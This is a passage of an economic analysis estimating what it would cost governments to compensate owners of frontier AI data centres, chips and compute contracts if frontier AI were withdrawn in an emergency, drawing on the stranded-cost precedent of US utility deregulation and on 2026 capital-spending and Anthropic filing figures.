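# What It Would Cost to Buy Out Frontier AI: Stranded Assets and Government Capacity to Pay

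## What a buyout of frontier AI would pay for

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the business of training them and serving them to customers. A few developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, make these models and run them on specialised chips in very large data centres. An emergency withdrawal is a government order that takes frontier AI out of use within weeks or months, for example because officials think the models are too dangerous to keep running. The data centres, chips, contracts and shares would then quickly lose much of their value. In a buyout, the government pays their owners for some or all of that loss.

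Pricing a buyout requires measuring the loss and identifying who would bear it. A way to measure the loss already exists, because American electric utilities went through something similar thirty years ago.

### Stranded assets

Traditionally, a US electric utility had a monopoly in its area, and state regulators set its prices high enough to repay its investments and give it a reasonable return. In the 1990s, states began to open this market to competing suppliers. Analysts expected prices to fall, so a utility with an expensive nuclear plant might never earn back what it had spent. *Electric Utilities* (Cohen 1998), a Congressional Budget Office primer, defined "stranded costs" as the decline in the value of generating assets due to the restructuring of the industry.

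Plants made up only about a third of the estimated sum. Another third came from long-term contracts to buy power or fuel at prices the new market would not support, and most of the rest came from regulators' promises that utilities could recover past costs through future rates. Public Utilities Fortnightly, a trade magazine, separated stranded assets (the plants) from stranded liabilities (the contracts), and AI has plenty of both. Some utilities also stood to gain, because old plants that customers had already paid for could sell power at higher prices under competition. Cohen wanted those gains subtracted. Estimates for the whole country ran from $10 billion to $500 billion, with most between $100 billion and $200 billion. Given that range, a precise figure for AI seems unlikely.

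The idea then moved to climate finance. Krause and colleagues argued in 1989 that a limit on carbon emissions would make fossil-fuel infrastructure obsolete early and cut the value of energy companies' shares. According to Caldecott, in *Introduction to Special Issue*, people forgot this work until after others had reinvented the argument in the early 2010s. Carbon Tracker's *Stranded Assets* quotes Mark Carney, then chair of the Financial Stability Board, saying that a 2°C limit on warming would strand "the vast majority of reserves" of oil, gas and coal. Accountants, economists, regulators and investors all defined stranded assets differently, so in 2013 Caldecott and two colleagues proposed a broad definition: assets that have suffered "unanticipated or premature write-downs, devaluations, or conversion to liabilities".

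More recently, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down* applied the term "stranded assets" to AI chips, data centres and the power plants that supply them, with a market crash as the cause. An owner whose assets are stranded by a crash has usually just made a bad investment, but one whose assets are stranded by a government order can seek compensation from the government.

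For an emergency withdrawal the definition comes down to a subtraction:

**stranded value = value before the withdrawal − value in the best remaining use**

The second term is the salvage value, which is what the assets are worth in their best remaining use. In an invented example, a cloud company owns AI servers worth $100 million the day before the order. Afterwards, it could rent them to film studios and drug researchers, a business a buyer would pay $35 million for, or sell them for parts for $10 million. The salvage value is the higher figure, $35 million, so the stranded value is $65 million. If the order also banned the rentals, the salvage value would fall to $10 million and the stranded value would rise to $90 million. Prices drop once investors suspect an order is coming, so a "before" value taken on the final day would understate the loss.

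### Why a government might pay

Owners who face a large loss will fight it. *Power Play* (The American Prospect, 2001) recounts that in the 1990s utilities threatened to litigate for as long as possible against any deregulation plan that did not give them 100 percent of their stranded investments. Cohen found that the dispute over stranded costs was holding up deregulation in many states. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission had ruled in May 1996 that certain utilities could recover all of their stranded costs in the part of the market under federal control. Krause and colleagues had expected something similar for fossil fuels, where governments might have to offer money before the owners of capital would accept the risk.

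Fairness is a separate argument for payment, and probably a weaker one for AI. Utilities could say that regulators had approved their plants and had sometimes told them to sign the contracts that later lost money. Their opponents replied that utilities had already earned generous returns, had seen the change coming, and had no better claim than other industries that survived deregulation without help. Cohen thought the case for payment was strongest where government had directed the investment and weaker where companies had chosen it themselves. AI companies mostly built because they expected to profit, so their case is weak by that test.

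The practical argument for paying owners is stronger for AI than it was for electricity. An emergency withdrawal can't wait a few years for the courts, as deregulation could, and it depends on the owners' own staff to shut down systems that few outsiders understand. Payment may buy their cooperation. But the utilities demanded full recovery, so a government that offers half may still be sued. A guarantee of full payment would also give owners little reason to find a good second use for their assets.

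### Where a customer's dollar goes

Suppose a company pays Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, one dollar to use a model. Anthropic is the easiest developer to follow because it published a prospectus for a share sale in October 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that it spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 and took in $16.286 billion of revenue. About 55 cents of the dollar therefore went on computing capacity, which the industry calls compute. The share was about 48 cents in the second quarter, based on figures in Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026). It was nearer 60 cents in the third quarter, for which Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the spending at nearly $10 billion and Mowshowitz's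 *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) gives revenue of $16.8 billion.

Only part of this compute money pays for serving customers. *AI Value Capture* (Nishball, Patel and Cheang, 2026) estimated that Anthropic's gross margin on serving its models (the share of revenue left after direct costs) had passed 70 percent by May 2026. That implies that serving takes less than 30 cents of each dollar of revenue. Most of the remaining compute money goes into developing the next models.

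The 55 cents goes largely to cloud companies. Anthropic and OpenAI mostly rent their computing, while Google and Meta mostly own theirs, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The largest owners of computing, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google's parent Alphabet, are called hyperscalers. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that servers account for 60 percent of the cost of owning and running a typical large AI data centre. If cloud companies charged only their costs, 33 of the 55 cents would go on servers. They charge more, so 33 cents is the most that could go on servers.

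According to Nishball and colleagues, Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, aims for a gross margin in the mid-70s percent on its systems. At that margin, out of 33 cents spent on Nvidia machines, it would keep roughly 25 and pay about 8 to the companies that make the parts. Nvidia earns nothing on the chips that Google and Amazon design themselves. The campaign group PauseAI reports in *Building the Pause Button* that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes roughly 90 percent of modern AI chips and depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Memory is chip designers' largest component expense, which Epoch AI put at 63 percent of component spending at the end of 2025.

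Many of Anthropic's customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. But Anthropic has promised minimum payments to Microsoft, Google and Amazon "regardless of actual usage", according to Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, and it can end those agreements only after a serious breach by the supplier. Either side can cancel Anthropic's contracts with SpaceXAI on 90 days' notice after a first period that runs into early 2027. If a government took Anthropic's models off the market, the company's revenue would stop almost at once, but it would still owe the minimum payments unless the contracts or a court excused them. The cloud companies would bear the loss on any amount Anthropic couldn't pay.

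Google, Amazon and Microsoft sell computing to Anthropic, own shares in it, compete with it and buy its models. Amazon also holds $6.2 billion of older loans to Anthropic, which it can choose to recover by paying Anthropic less under their other agreements. These overlapping roles make it easy to count a loss twice. A data centre is valuable because a tenant will pay rent for it, so a government that compensated Google for both the lost rent and the full drop in the value of the building and chips would pay for the same loss twice.

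### Stocks, flows and three kinds of value

A stock is an amount at one moment, and a flow is an amount over a period. By Mowshowitz's figures, Anthropic has $131 billion of money on hand, which is a stock, and third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, which is a flow. The two cannot meaningfully be added, but one can be converted into the other. For a data centre with one gigawatt of computing equipment, Epoch AI multiplies the up-front cost of servers by 0.24 to get a yearly cost that covers both wear and the return investors expect, so a billion dollars of servers costs $240 million a year. The result depends heavily on how long the equipment lasts. Epoch estimates that the whole site costs about $8.5 billion a year, but $13 billion if servers and networking last only three years and $7 billion if they last seven.

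Book value is what the owner paid minus depreciation, the yearly allowance for wear and ageing. Market value is what a buyer would pay today, including for expected future profits. When California and Massachusetts made utilities sell their plants, the stranded cost was roughly book value minus the sale price. That method works when an asset loses value steadily, but AI chips haven't always done so. Nishball and colleagues reported that the price of a one-year rental of Nvidia's H100, by then an old model, rose 40 percent between October 2025 and the following spring. During a shortage like that, book value can be well below what the owner would lose.

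A sunk cost is money already spent that no decision can recover, so it should not affect whether a government withdraws frontier AI. Owners will still base their compensation claims mainly on it. Compensation moves the loss from shareholders to taxpayers without reducing it.

### Three scopes of withdrawal

How much value an order strands depends on what it forbids. A *training halt* bans training new frontier models but leaves existing ones in service. PauseAI campaigns for a broadly similar measure, an international ban on creating superintelligent AI, with controls on chips and inspections to catch large training runs. A *service withdrawal* bans training and also takes existing frontier models away from customers, but allows other computing to continue. A *compute shutdown* switches off large AI data centres regardless of their use.

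| Asset | Training halt | Service withdrawal | Compute shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing frontier models | Keep earning | Lose nearly all their value | Lose nearly all their value |
| Expected profits from future models | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Developers' contracts for computing | Partly surplus | Mostly surplus | Suppliers cannot deliver |
| Chips already installed | Move from training to serving | Move to other computing, at lower prices | Idle, or sold for small sites |
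| Data-centre buildings and power equipment | In use, though expansion slows | Partly empty | Idle |
| Chip makers' order books | Shrink | Shrink further | Collapse |

The training halt looks mild in the table, and for physical assets it probably would be, at least at first. Demand for computing outran supply through most of 2026, so chips that had been training models could serve customers instead. Company values could suffer more, because investors have paid for growth that depends on better models. On Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus, Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it did not use AI to speed up its AI development. A halt that bound every developer would remove that danger, and existing models might earn money for longer with no successors to replace them. That gain would be subtracted from the buyout price, as with the utilities' old plants.

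A compute shutdown, unlike a service withdrawal, would strand a great deal of property whose owners have little to do with frontier AI. At the end of 2025 the five developers with the most computing probably used less than half of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI. The rest ran things like recommender systems for posts and advertisements, smaller developers' models, and software for biology and robotics. Frontier developers' share has probably grown since then, because OpenAI and Anthropic were adding capacity faster than the industry as a whole. Some of the stranded property would belong to electric utilities, which are building power plants and lines for data centres. Ari Peskoe of Harvard Law School told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that much of the local equipment would probably be unnecessary if many data centres closed. He expected some utilities to ask regulators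 to let them recover the cost from all their customers, much as they did in the 1990s.

An estimate starts with how many data centres and chips there are and what else they could be used for. It then covers contracts, leases and debt, followed by the market value of the companies. The next step is to estimate lost revenue and the losses of customers and the wider economy, many of which no owner could claim. The estimator needs all of this before deciding, partly on legal grounds, which losses the government would pay for and adding them up. The last steps are to compare the total with past compensation packages and public finances, and to look for ways of paying that reduce it or spread it over time.

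## Counting the data centres and chips, and what they could still be used for

Nobody has a complete list of the world's AI data centres. The research group Epoch AI keeps a partial list, drawing on satellite images and permits. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the list covers 86 sites with about 44 percent of the world's AI computing. An estimator can instead start from what the owners have spent, then check the result against the number of chips and the electricity those chips need.

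### What the owners have spent

Capital expenditure is spending on long-lived assets such as buildings, power equipment and servers. The market research firm TrendForce tracks it for nine large cloud companies: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle in the US, and Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent in China. In October, TrendForce forecast that the nine would spend $957 billion in 2026, up 106 percent on 2025, and more than $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026).

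Four American companies account for most of this. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts their total planned spending for 2026 at $720 billion to $740 billion: about $220 billion from Amazon, $195–205 billion from Google, $170 billion from Microsoft and $135–145 billion from Meta. They had spent more than $515 billion of that by the end of September.

Forecasts of this spending have been much too low. In October 2025, TrendForce's *CSP CapEx to Soar Past US$520 Billion in 2026* (2025) forecast more than $520 billion for eight of the nine companies (all but ByteDance). By May 2026, TrendForce (2026) expected $830 billion from all nine. With a month of 2026 left, the $957 billion figure is fairly reliable, but the figure for 2027 could easily be wrong by hundreds of billions.

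Some of this spending is not for AI. Amazon also builds warehouses, and its cloud division accounted for only $51 billion of the $79 billion the company spent in the third quarter. The AI share of the nine companies' 2026 spending is probably between 58 and 72 percent.

The higher figure comes from server sales. The research firm TrendForce expects sales of AI servers to reach about $479 billion in 2026. IDC put sales of all servers at $166 billion in the second quarter, an annual rate of $665 billion, so AI servers would be about 72 percent of the market. The lower figure starts from Google's accounts, which show that 65 percent of its spending on technical infrastructure went to servers and networking and 35 percent to data centres. At that ratio, $479 billion of AI servers implies about $740 billion of AI investment worldwide.

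The nine companies probably own three-quarters of the world's AI computing. Epoch AI estimates that the five American ones held 71 percent at the end of 2025, and its *AI chips* puts all of China at about 10 percent. Three-quarters of $740 billion is $555 billion, or 58 percent of what the nine are spending. The calculation below uses 65 percent.

Nvidia's sales allow a rough estimate of the AI share in earlier years. Epoch AI puts its data-centre revenue at $47.5 billion in the year to January 2024 and $115.3 billion in the year after. The same method gives about 35 percent for 2023 and 50 percent for 2024. For 2025, 60 percent is a reasonable guess.

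### The perpetual inventory

Economists usually estimate a stock of capital by the perpetual inventory method. Each year they write down whatever was left from the year before, then add the new investment:

**stock now = stock a year ago × (1 − yearly write-down) + investment since then**

In symbols, Kₜ = (1 − δ)Kₜ₋₁ + Iₜ, where δ is the write-down rate.

The figures for earlier years are calculated from TrendForce's growth rates. If spending rose 106 percent to $957 billion in 2026, it was $465 billion in 2025. In its 2025 forecast, TrendForce put that year's spending 61 percent above 2024's and about equal to 2023 and 2024 combined, which implies $261 billion for 2024 and $159 billion for 2023. For 2026, the table counts only 90 percent of the full-year figure because the four big American spenders will have spent about that share of their planned totals by the end of November. The write-down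 rate is 25 percent.

| Year | Nine companies' capital expenditure | AI share | AI investment | AI stock at end of period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $159bn | 35% | $56bn | $56bn |
| 2024 | $261bn | 50% | $130bn | $172bn |
| 2025 | $465bn | 60% | $279bn | $408bn |
| 2026, to end of November | $861bn | 65% | $560bn | $866bn |

In one row, for example, the $408 billion left at the end of 2025 falls by a quarter to $306 billion, and $560 billion of new investment raises the total to $866 billion. If the nine companies own three-quarters of the world's AI computing, the world total is about $1.15 trillion. Worldwide spending before any write-downs was about $1.37 trillion.

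The AI shares are the weakest part of this estimate, but it can be checked without them. Epoch AI put US investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking at 1.4 percent of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, or roughly $460 billion a year. About 72 percent of AI computing has ended up in the US since 2022, so worldwide investment was running at about $640 billion a year. The four big American spenders plan to spend 37 percent more in 2026 than they would at their first-quarter pace. Raising the worldwide figure by the same percentage gives $880 billion for the year, compared with $830 billion from the method in the table.

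The timing of a buyout affects its cost more than any of these choices. If TrendForce's forecast for 2027 is right, the same formula gives a world stock of about $2.2 trillion at the end of that year. A government that waited a year would pay roughly twice as much for the physical assets.

### Checking the total against power

The AI industry measures data centres by the electricity they can draw. Epoch AI estimates that each gigawatt of a typical AI data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run.

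Published costs per gigawatt differ partly because some are based on the power of the computing equipment alone and others on the site's total power, which includes cooling. The $38 billion figure is of the first kind. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers hub* estimates $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, with $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for everything else, but only about $30 billion per gigawatt of total site power. The campus that Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, cost about $35 billion for 1.1 gigawatts, by Epoch AI's estimate. Multiplying a cost based on one measure of power by a capacity based on the other can easily make an estimate wrong by a quarter.

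According to Epoch AI, all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would have needed about 30 gigawatts, including cooling and other overheads. Many of those chips were not yet running. Epoch measures computing power in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match it on paper. By that measure, makers had sold about 20 million, and owners were running 12 to 16 million. That implies 18 to 24 gigawatts in use, or 16 to 21 without cooling and other building loads. At $38 billion per gigawatt, those 16 to 21 gigawatts would have cost $600 billion to $800 billion.

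The spending figures give $620 billion for the same date, before write-downs, which is near the bottom of the range. The range may be somewhat high, because the 30-gigawatt figure is based on data centres needing 2.5 times the power their chips use, whereas Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* puts the multiple at roughly two. With a multiple of two, the range becomes $480 billion to $640 billion.

Updating the estimate to November 2026 requires another assumption, about how fast power needs grew. The world's AI computing capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in a year, but power needs grew more slowly because newer chips do more computing per watt. OpenAI's power needs roughly tripled in 2025 while its computing quadrupled. If the whole world followed that ratio, computing equipment now draws 29 to 39 gigawatts and would have cost $1.1 trillion to $1.5 trillion new. The $1.37 trillion of recorded spending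 falls within that range, which is encouraging, although both methods rely on Nvidia's reported sales and so aren't fully independent.

Rising component prices make the cost of rebuilding harder to estimate. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecasts that contract prices for server memory will rise by about 270 percent in 2026, and that memory will account for 47 percent of cloud companies' capital expenditure that year and 68 percent in 2027. Those shares look too high. If Google's budget is typical, memory at 47 percent of capital expenditure would take up nearly three-quarters of spending on servers and networking, leaving very little for Nvidia. Microsoft's plans in the spring suggest a smaller effect, since TrendForce attributed about $25 billion of the company's $190 billion in planned capital expenditure to higher component prices. Even so, a government that promised owners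 the replacement cost of their equipment could owe more for a server bought in 2024 than the owner paid for it.

### Where the chips are

The value that a buyout would strand depends on how many servers are running, how many are still in crates and how many are on order. By the end of October 2025, Nvidia had shipped about 4 million chips of its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation, excluding sales to China. An H100 cost about $25,600 on average in 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, and a Blackwell chip in the common GB200 system cost $33,000 to $42,000.

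Nvidia's data-centre revenue from February 2022 to October 2025 was $309 billion. If servers and networking are 65 percent of the cost of a data centre, the sites that house this equipment cost about $475 billion, including the equipment itself. That leaves $145 billion of the $620 billion for sites that run chips from Google, Amazon and other designers, and for Nvidia's last two months of the year. Nvidia had sold a little over 13 million of the 20 million H100 equivalents, so $145 billion looks too little to cover the remaining chips, which number just under 7 million. Google and Amazon pay much less for chips they design themselves, but their buildings cost as much as anyone else's. The $620 billion is therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

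At the recent growth rate of 2.6-fold a year, the 20 million H100 equivalents of December 2025 would have become about 48 million by the end of November 2026. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes a delay of half a quarter to two quarters between the sale of a chip and its first use, with one quarter as the middle estimate. Sales growing at this rate increase the total by 27 percent a quarter, so a one-quarter delay means about a fifth of all chips ever sold are not yet running.

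| Stage | Amount, end of November 2026 unless stated |
|---|---|
| In service | About 38 million H100 equivalents (30–43 million) |
| Delivered but not installed | About 10 million H100 equivalents (5–18 million) |
| Held by makers | About $30 billion at cost, if they hold one quarter's output |
| On order | $95 billion at the server maker Dell alone, end of July |

The $30 billion for makers' stocks is only illustrative. AI server sales run at about $120 billion a quarter, and Nvidia's margin suggests that the contents cost about 25% of that to make. An estimator should replace the $30 billion with the inventory figures in each maker's accounts. Those accounts record chips at what they cost to make, so the same chip adds about four times as much to a cost-based bill once a cloud company has bought it at the sale price.

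Orders differ from installed assets because the chips may not exist yet. Dell's backlog was nearly six times its quarterly sales of AI servers. Google had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September, which are contracts rather than installed capital. Some suppliers now demand payment in advance, and that payment can appear in the buyer's capital expenditure before anything ships. Counting both the prepayment and the order would make the government pay twice.

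### What a gigawatt earns

A courtroom valuer might measure an owner's loss by the income the site would have produced, rather than by its cost. *The Compute Coalition*, a paper for the American think tank the Carnegie Endowment, uses this approach to value a 100-megawatt data centre full of GB200 systems (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). The model assumes that the site runs for twelve years, with new chips every four, and is then worth eight times its average yearly earnings. It discounts future cash flows at 6 percent a year above inflation. The American version of the data centre is worth about $10 billion, or $100 billion per gigawatt, which is more than two and a half times what it costs to build.

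At $100 billion per gigawatt, the 29 to 39 gigawatts now installed would cost about $3 trillion to $4 trillion. But much of that value comes from chips that nobody has bought yet, because the model includes profits on two later generations of equipment and any profits after the twelfth year. An owner who claimed $100 billion per gigawatt would be asking the government to pay for expected future profits, which belong in an estimate of the company's market value.

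The same inputs can be used to value only the chips already in place. At full capacity, the model's data centre initially earns nearly $200 million a month, which scales to about $24 billion a year for a gigawatt. If chip rents fall 30 percent a year, the site costs $0.9 billion a year to run, and the chips last four years, the gigawatt's income is worth about $51 billion today, before tax. If rents instead fall by half each year, it is worth $38 billion, which happens to equal the building cost. Both rates are consistent with the model, in which monthly revenue could drop into the tens of millions before the owner replaces the chips.

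Phillips-Robins and colleagues assumed that each chip rents for $10 an hour and is used 70 percent of the time, which averages $7 an hour. Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic paid about $1.95 an hour per H100 equivalent in 2024. A GB200 chip counts as about 2.5 H100s, so it would have rented for about $5 an hour, or $6.40 after the price rises of 2026. On this basis, large customers pay less than the list price, but not drastically less. For chips already installed, estimates based on income and on cost are similar, and the cost estimates need fewer guesses.

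### How fast AI chips lose value

Owners, investors and analysts disagree about how long AI chips stay valuable. Google writes off servers and networking over six years and data centres over seven to forty. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assumed that chips would be replaced after four years and acknowledged that this was controversial. In Transformer's *What happens when the AI bubble bursts?*, the economist Shane Greenstein of Harvard Business School expected AI data centres to have a shelf life of perhaps three to five years. According to the same article, the investor Harris Kupperman first thought the industry needed $160 billion of revenue a year for a decade to break even on its 2025 investment, then raised the figure to at least $320 billion because he expected the data centres to become obsolete so quickly.

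Straight-line depreciation takes 17 percent of the purchase price each year over a six-year life, 25 percent over a four-year life, and 33 percent over a three-year life. Write-downs of 15, 25 and 35 percent therefore roughly cover the range of lifetimes in dispute.

Those who expect chips to have short useful lives can point to Nvidia's decision to release new designs every year instead of every two, and to falling rental prices. A one-year H100 rental fell from about $3 an hour in 2023 to the low $2s during 2024. H100 rents then rebounded during the shortage, and Epoch AI saw the price of chip time generally rise about 30 percent in 2026. Purchase prices moved less. The average price of an H100 fell from about $30,700 in 2023 to $25,600 in 2025, or about 9 percent a year. That limits resale prices, since few buyers would pay more for a used chip than for a new one.

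So far, the people who expected chips to last have been more accurate. A six-year life, which looked optimistic in 2024, now looks reasonable. But old chips held their value because new ones were scarce, and an emergency withdrawal would end the scarcity. An owner could fairly use slow depreciation to value chips before the order, but their value might collapse afterwards.

| Yearly write-down | World AI stock, end of November 2026 | Same, with purchases half a year old on average |
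|---|---|---|
| 15% | $1.23tn | $1.14tn |
| 25% | $1.15tn | $1.01tn |
| 35% | $1.08tn | $0.89tn |

The dispute over the write-down rate changes the total less than its intensity would suggest, because more than half of all AI investment since 2023 took place in 2026, and the basic formula doesn't write anything down in the year of purchase. The last column corrects for this by treating each purchase as if it were made mid-year, which multiplies the total by one minus half the write-down rate. That probably overcorrects, because some of the money went on equipment still in crates and buildings still under construction. Moving the AI share for 2026 from 58 to 72 percent would change the total by about $160 billion, as much as the gap between the 15 and 35 percent rows in the middle column. The write-down rate will matter more once investment stops doubling every year.

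These rates also apply to the whole data centre. If buildings and power equipment are 35 percent of the cost and lose 5 percent of their value a year, an overall rate of 25 percent implies that chips and networking lose about 35 percent a year. An overall rate of 35 percent implies that they lose half their value every year, which the evidence on prices doesn't support. A fair working figure for the value of the world's AI data centres and chips at the end of November 2026 is $1.1 trillion, with about $700 billion in computing hardware and $400 billion in buildings, land and power equipment. The American share, at 72 percent, is about $800 billion.

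### How much of it serves frontier AI

A training halt or a service withdrawal would not touch most of this equipment directly. Since its May estimate that the top five developers probably used less than half of the world's AI computing, Epoch AI has produced firmer numbers for each of them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) has these middle estimates for December 2025, in H100 equivalents:

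| Developer | Computing used | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Together they come to 6.1 million, which was 38 percent of the chips in service if installation takes one quarter and 51 percent if it takes two. The figures for Google and Meta are the least certain, because both companies also use AI chips to choose which posts and advertisements to show, and Google rents many of its chips to outside customers.

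The share has probably risen in 2026. If OpenAI and Anthropic quadrupled their computing again, as OpenAI did in each of the two previous years, and the other three grew as fast as the world total, the five would now use about 18 million of the 38 million H100 equivalents in service, or 47 percent. With the longer installation delay, the share would be over 60 percent. Half is a reasonable assumption for pricing a withdrawal.

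### Why a sudden sale lowers the price

An owner selling one surplus server gets the market price, but that price would fall if every owner had surplus servers in the same week. It could fall very far because chips cost so little to run. In the Carnegie example, a gigawatt earns $24 billion in its first year, while Epoch puts the running cost at $0.9 billion. Rents could drop by more than 90 percent before an owner saved money by switching the machines off. Nearly all the surplus chips would therefore stay on the market, and rents would have to fall until new users wanted them.

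How far prices fall depends on how much more computing people use when it gets cheaper, which economists call the elasticity of demand. With an elasticity of 1, total spending on computing stays the same, so doubling the supply halves the price. In general, the new price is the old price multiplied by (old supply ÷ new supply) raised to the power 1 ÷ elasticity.

A training halt would free the computing that developers use to build new models, which was about half of OpenAI's total in 2025. The five frontier developers account for half of the world's AI computing, so if the others are similar to OpenAI, a halt would free a quarter of the world's total. The remaining uses would have to grow by a third to absorb it. A service withdrawal would free the five developers' entire half, and the remaining uses would have to double.

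| Elasticity of demand | Price after a training halt | Price after a service withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 56% of the old price | 25% of the old price |
| 1 | 75% | 50% |
| 2 | 87% | 71% |

The higher elasticities seem right for a training halt, because customers have been waiting for computing all year. A price at 75 to 87 percent of its pre-halt level would return rents roughly to where they were at the start of 2026. The lower elasticities are safer for a service withdrawal, because recommender systems and biology labs can't double their use of chips in a month, although some customers of the withdrawn models would switch to weaker ones that remain legal.

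Lower rents would also hurt owners who have nothing to do with frontier AI. In a service withdrawal, the half of the hardware that serves other uses would lose $175 billion to $260 billion in value, even though the order would not cover it. Whether the government owes those owners anything is a legal question, but an estimate that left out their losses would be much too low.

### What buildings and grid connections keep

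Data centre buildings are less specialised than chips, and power equipment is less specialised than either. According to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, the brokerage Bernstein attributes close to one-third of a data centre's cost to mechanical and electrical systems. Generators and turbines make up about 6 percent of the total, transformers 5 percent and backup power supplies 4 percent. Factories, hospitals and electric utilities buy the same equipment, and transformers have been hard to get. But cooling systems for dense racks of AI chips would have few other buyers.

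The grid connection may be the most valuable thing on the site. In the Carnegie model, each year of delay costs an American data centre about $5.5 billion per gigawatt, and a project that waits for the grid takes about thirty months to start operating. A finished site spares its next owner that wait. In a training halt, other cloud companies would still want the power, so the connection would keep nearly all its value. After a service withdrawal, there would be more sites than tenants for some time, and buyers would no longer pay extra for a site that is already connected.

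Location also makes these buildings harder to reuse. Greenstein notes that developers often put AI data centres where land and energy are cheap, far from the customers of ordinary cloud services. An old printing plant in Chicago became a data centre, but he found it much harder to think of a new use for a data centre "in the middle of Louisiana". A government might find its own uses for some sites, which could lower the net cost.

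### Salvage value in each scope

A compute shutdown would make the chips nearly worthless. Greenstein thinks a data centre full of AI chips is good at mathematics but bad at storage, backup and most other work. Another expert told Transformer that an abandoned data centre might mine cryptocurrency for cents on the dollar, but a shutdown of all large sites would rule that out too. Universities and small firms could take some chips, but far fewer than 48 million H100 equivalents. Ordinary memory modules and drives could go into other servers, and at 2026 prices they might be the most valuable scrap, until the sale lowered memory prices. A recovery of 5 to 10 percent on hardware seems about right.

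Generators, transformers and backup power supplies make up over 40 percent of the non-computing cost. Selling them at half price would recover about 20 percent of that cost, and the land and grid connection would add something. For buildings and power equipment, the table uses a range around 20 percent for the shutdown and rougher judgements for the other two scopes.

| | Training halt | Service withdrawal | Compute shutdown |
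|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware keeps (of $700bn) | 75–87% | 25–50% | 5–10% |
| Buildings and power keep (of $400bn) | 90–100% | 50–75% | 15–35% |
| Salvage value | $885bn–$1.01tn | $375–650bn | $95–210bn |
| Stranded value | $90–215bn | $450–725bn | $890bn–$1.0tn |

These sums assume that every country with large data centres acts together. If the US acted alone, American owners would try to sell their chips abroad, where frontier developers would still pay well for them. That would sharply reduce the stranded value, but it would also move computing power for dangerous models to countries where the order did not apply. Blocking those sales for safety would make the buyout more expensive for the government.

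## Adding contracts, leases and debt

Owners have already spent $1.1 trillion on data centres and chips, and they and their customers have committed to spend much more. Developers have agreed to rent computing for years ahead, cloud companies to lease buildings and buy chips, and power companies and lenders have put up money because of those agreements. An emergency withdrawal would break many of these commitments at once.

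Breaking a contract mostly moves a loss from one company to another. If Anthropic stops paying Amazon for computing, Anthropic saves the amount Amazon fails to collect. The total loss grows only when someone has started building something to fulfill the contract and it now has no use. The contracts therefore mainly help identify who would ask the government for money, and the enormous contract totals reported in the press are a poor guide to what a buyout would cost.

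### What Anthropic has promised

*Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) points out that Anthropic's October prospectus, *Form S-1* (2026), left the total blank. Reporters calculated their own totals, which differed by hundreds of billions of dollars.

Kahn counted at least $475 billion of cloud purchases. Four deals make up $389.9 billion of that: up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI (the AI arm of the rocket company SpaceX), $114.5 billion with Google, $110.0 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft. Kahn gives no breakdown of the larger figure, $750 billion, but three published numbers add up to almost exactly that: the $475 billion, $125.2 billion of rent on chips that Anthropic will lease for five years, and $150 billion for computing on Google's TPU chips between 2028 and 2031. The $150 billion is the top of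 Anthropic's estimate, which the company left out of its table of commitments because the price depends on what suppliers deliver.

Forlini reached $542 billion to $567 billion by adding the TPU estimate to $417 billion of purchases and leaving out the chip rent. Forlini describes the $417 billion as a deal signed on December 31, 2025, which is hard to reconcile with Global Data Center Hub's figure of $54.6 billion for all purchase commitments as of that date.

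Mowshowitz's total of roughly $800 billion probably includes other leases. According to Global Data Center Hub, Anthropic had $265.6 billion of purchase commitments and $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started at the end of June, and it later added about $245 billion of minimum obligations. These add up to $832 billion, with some overlap, so $800 billion was a reasonable estimate.

On November 2, Anthropic disclosed the total it had previously left blank, $895.4 billion in commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure (Rijo, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, 2026). An amendment on November 10 raised the total to $900.9 billion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, 2026). An estimate should use this last figure instead of the earlier ones, although it is still incomplete. *Anthropic reveals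 US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (Radar Digital, 2026) describes another $150 billion to $175 billion of expected payments that Anthropic excluded because the contracts set no fixed amount.

### How much of it suppliers could collect

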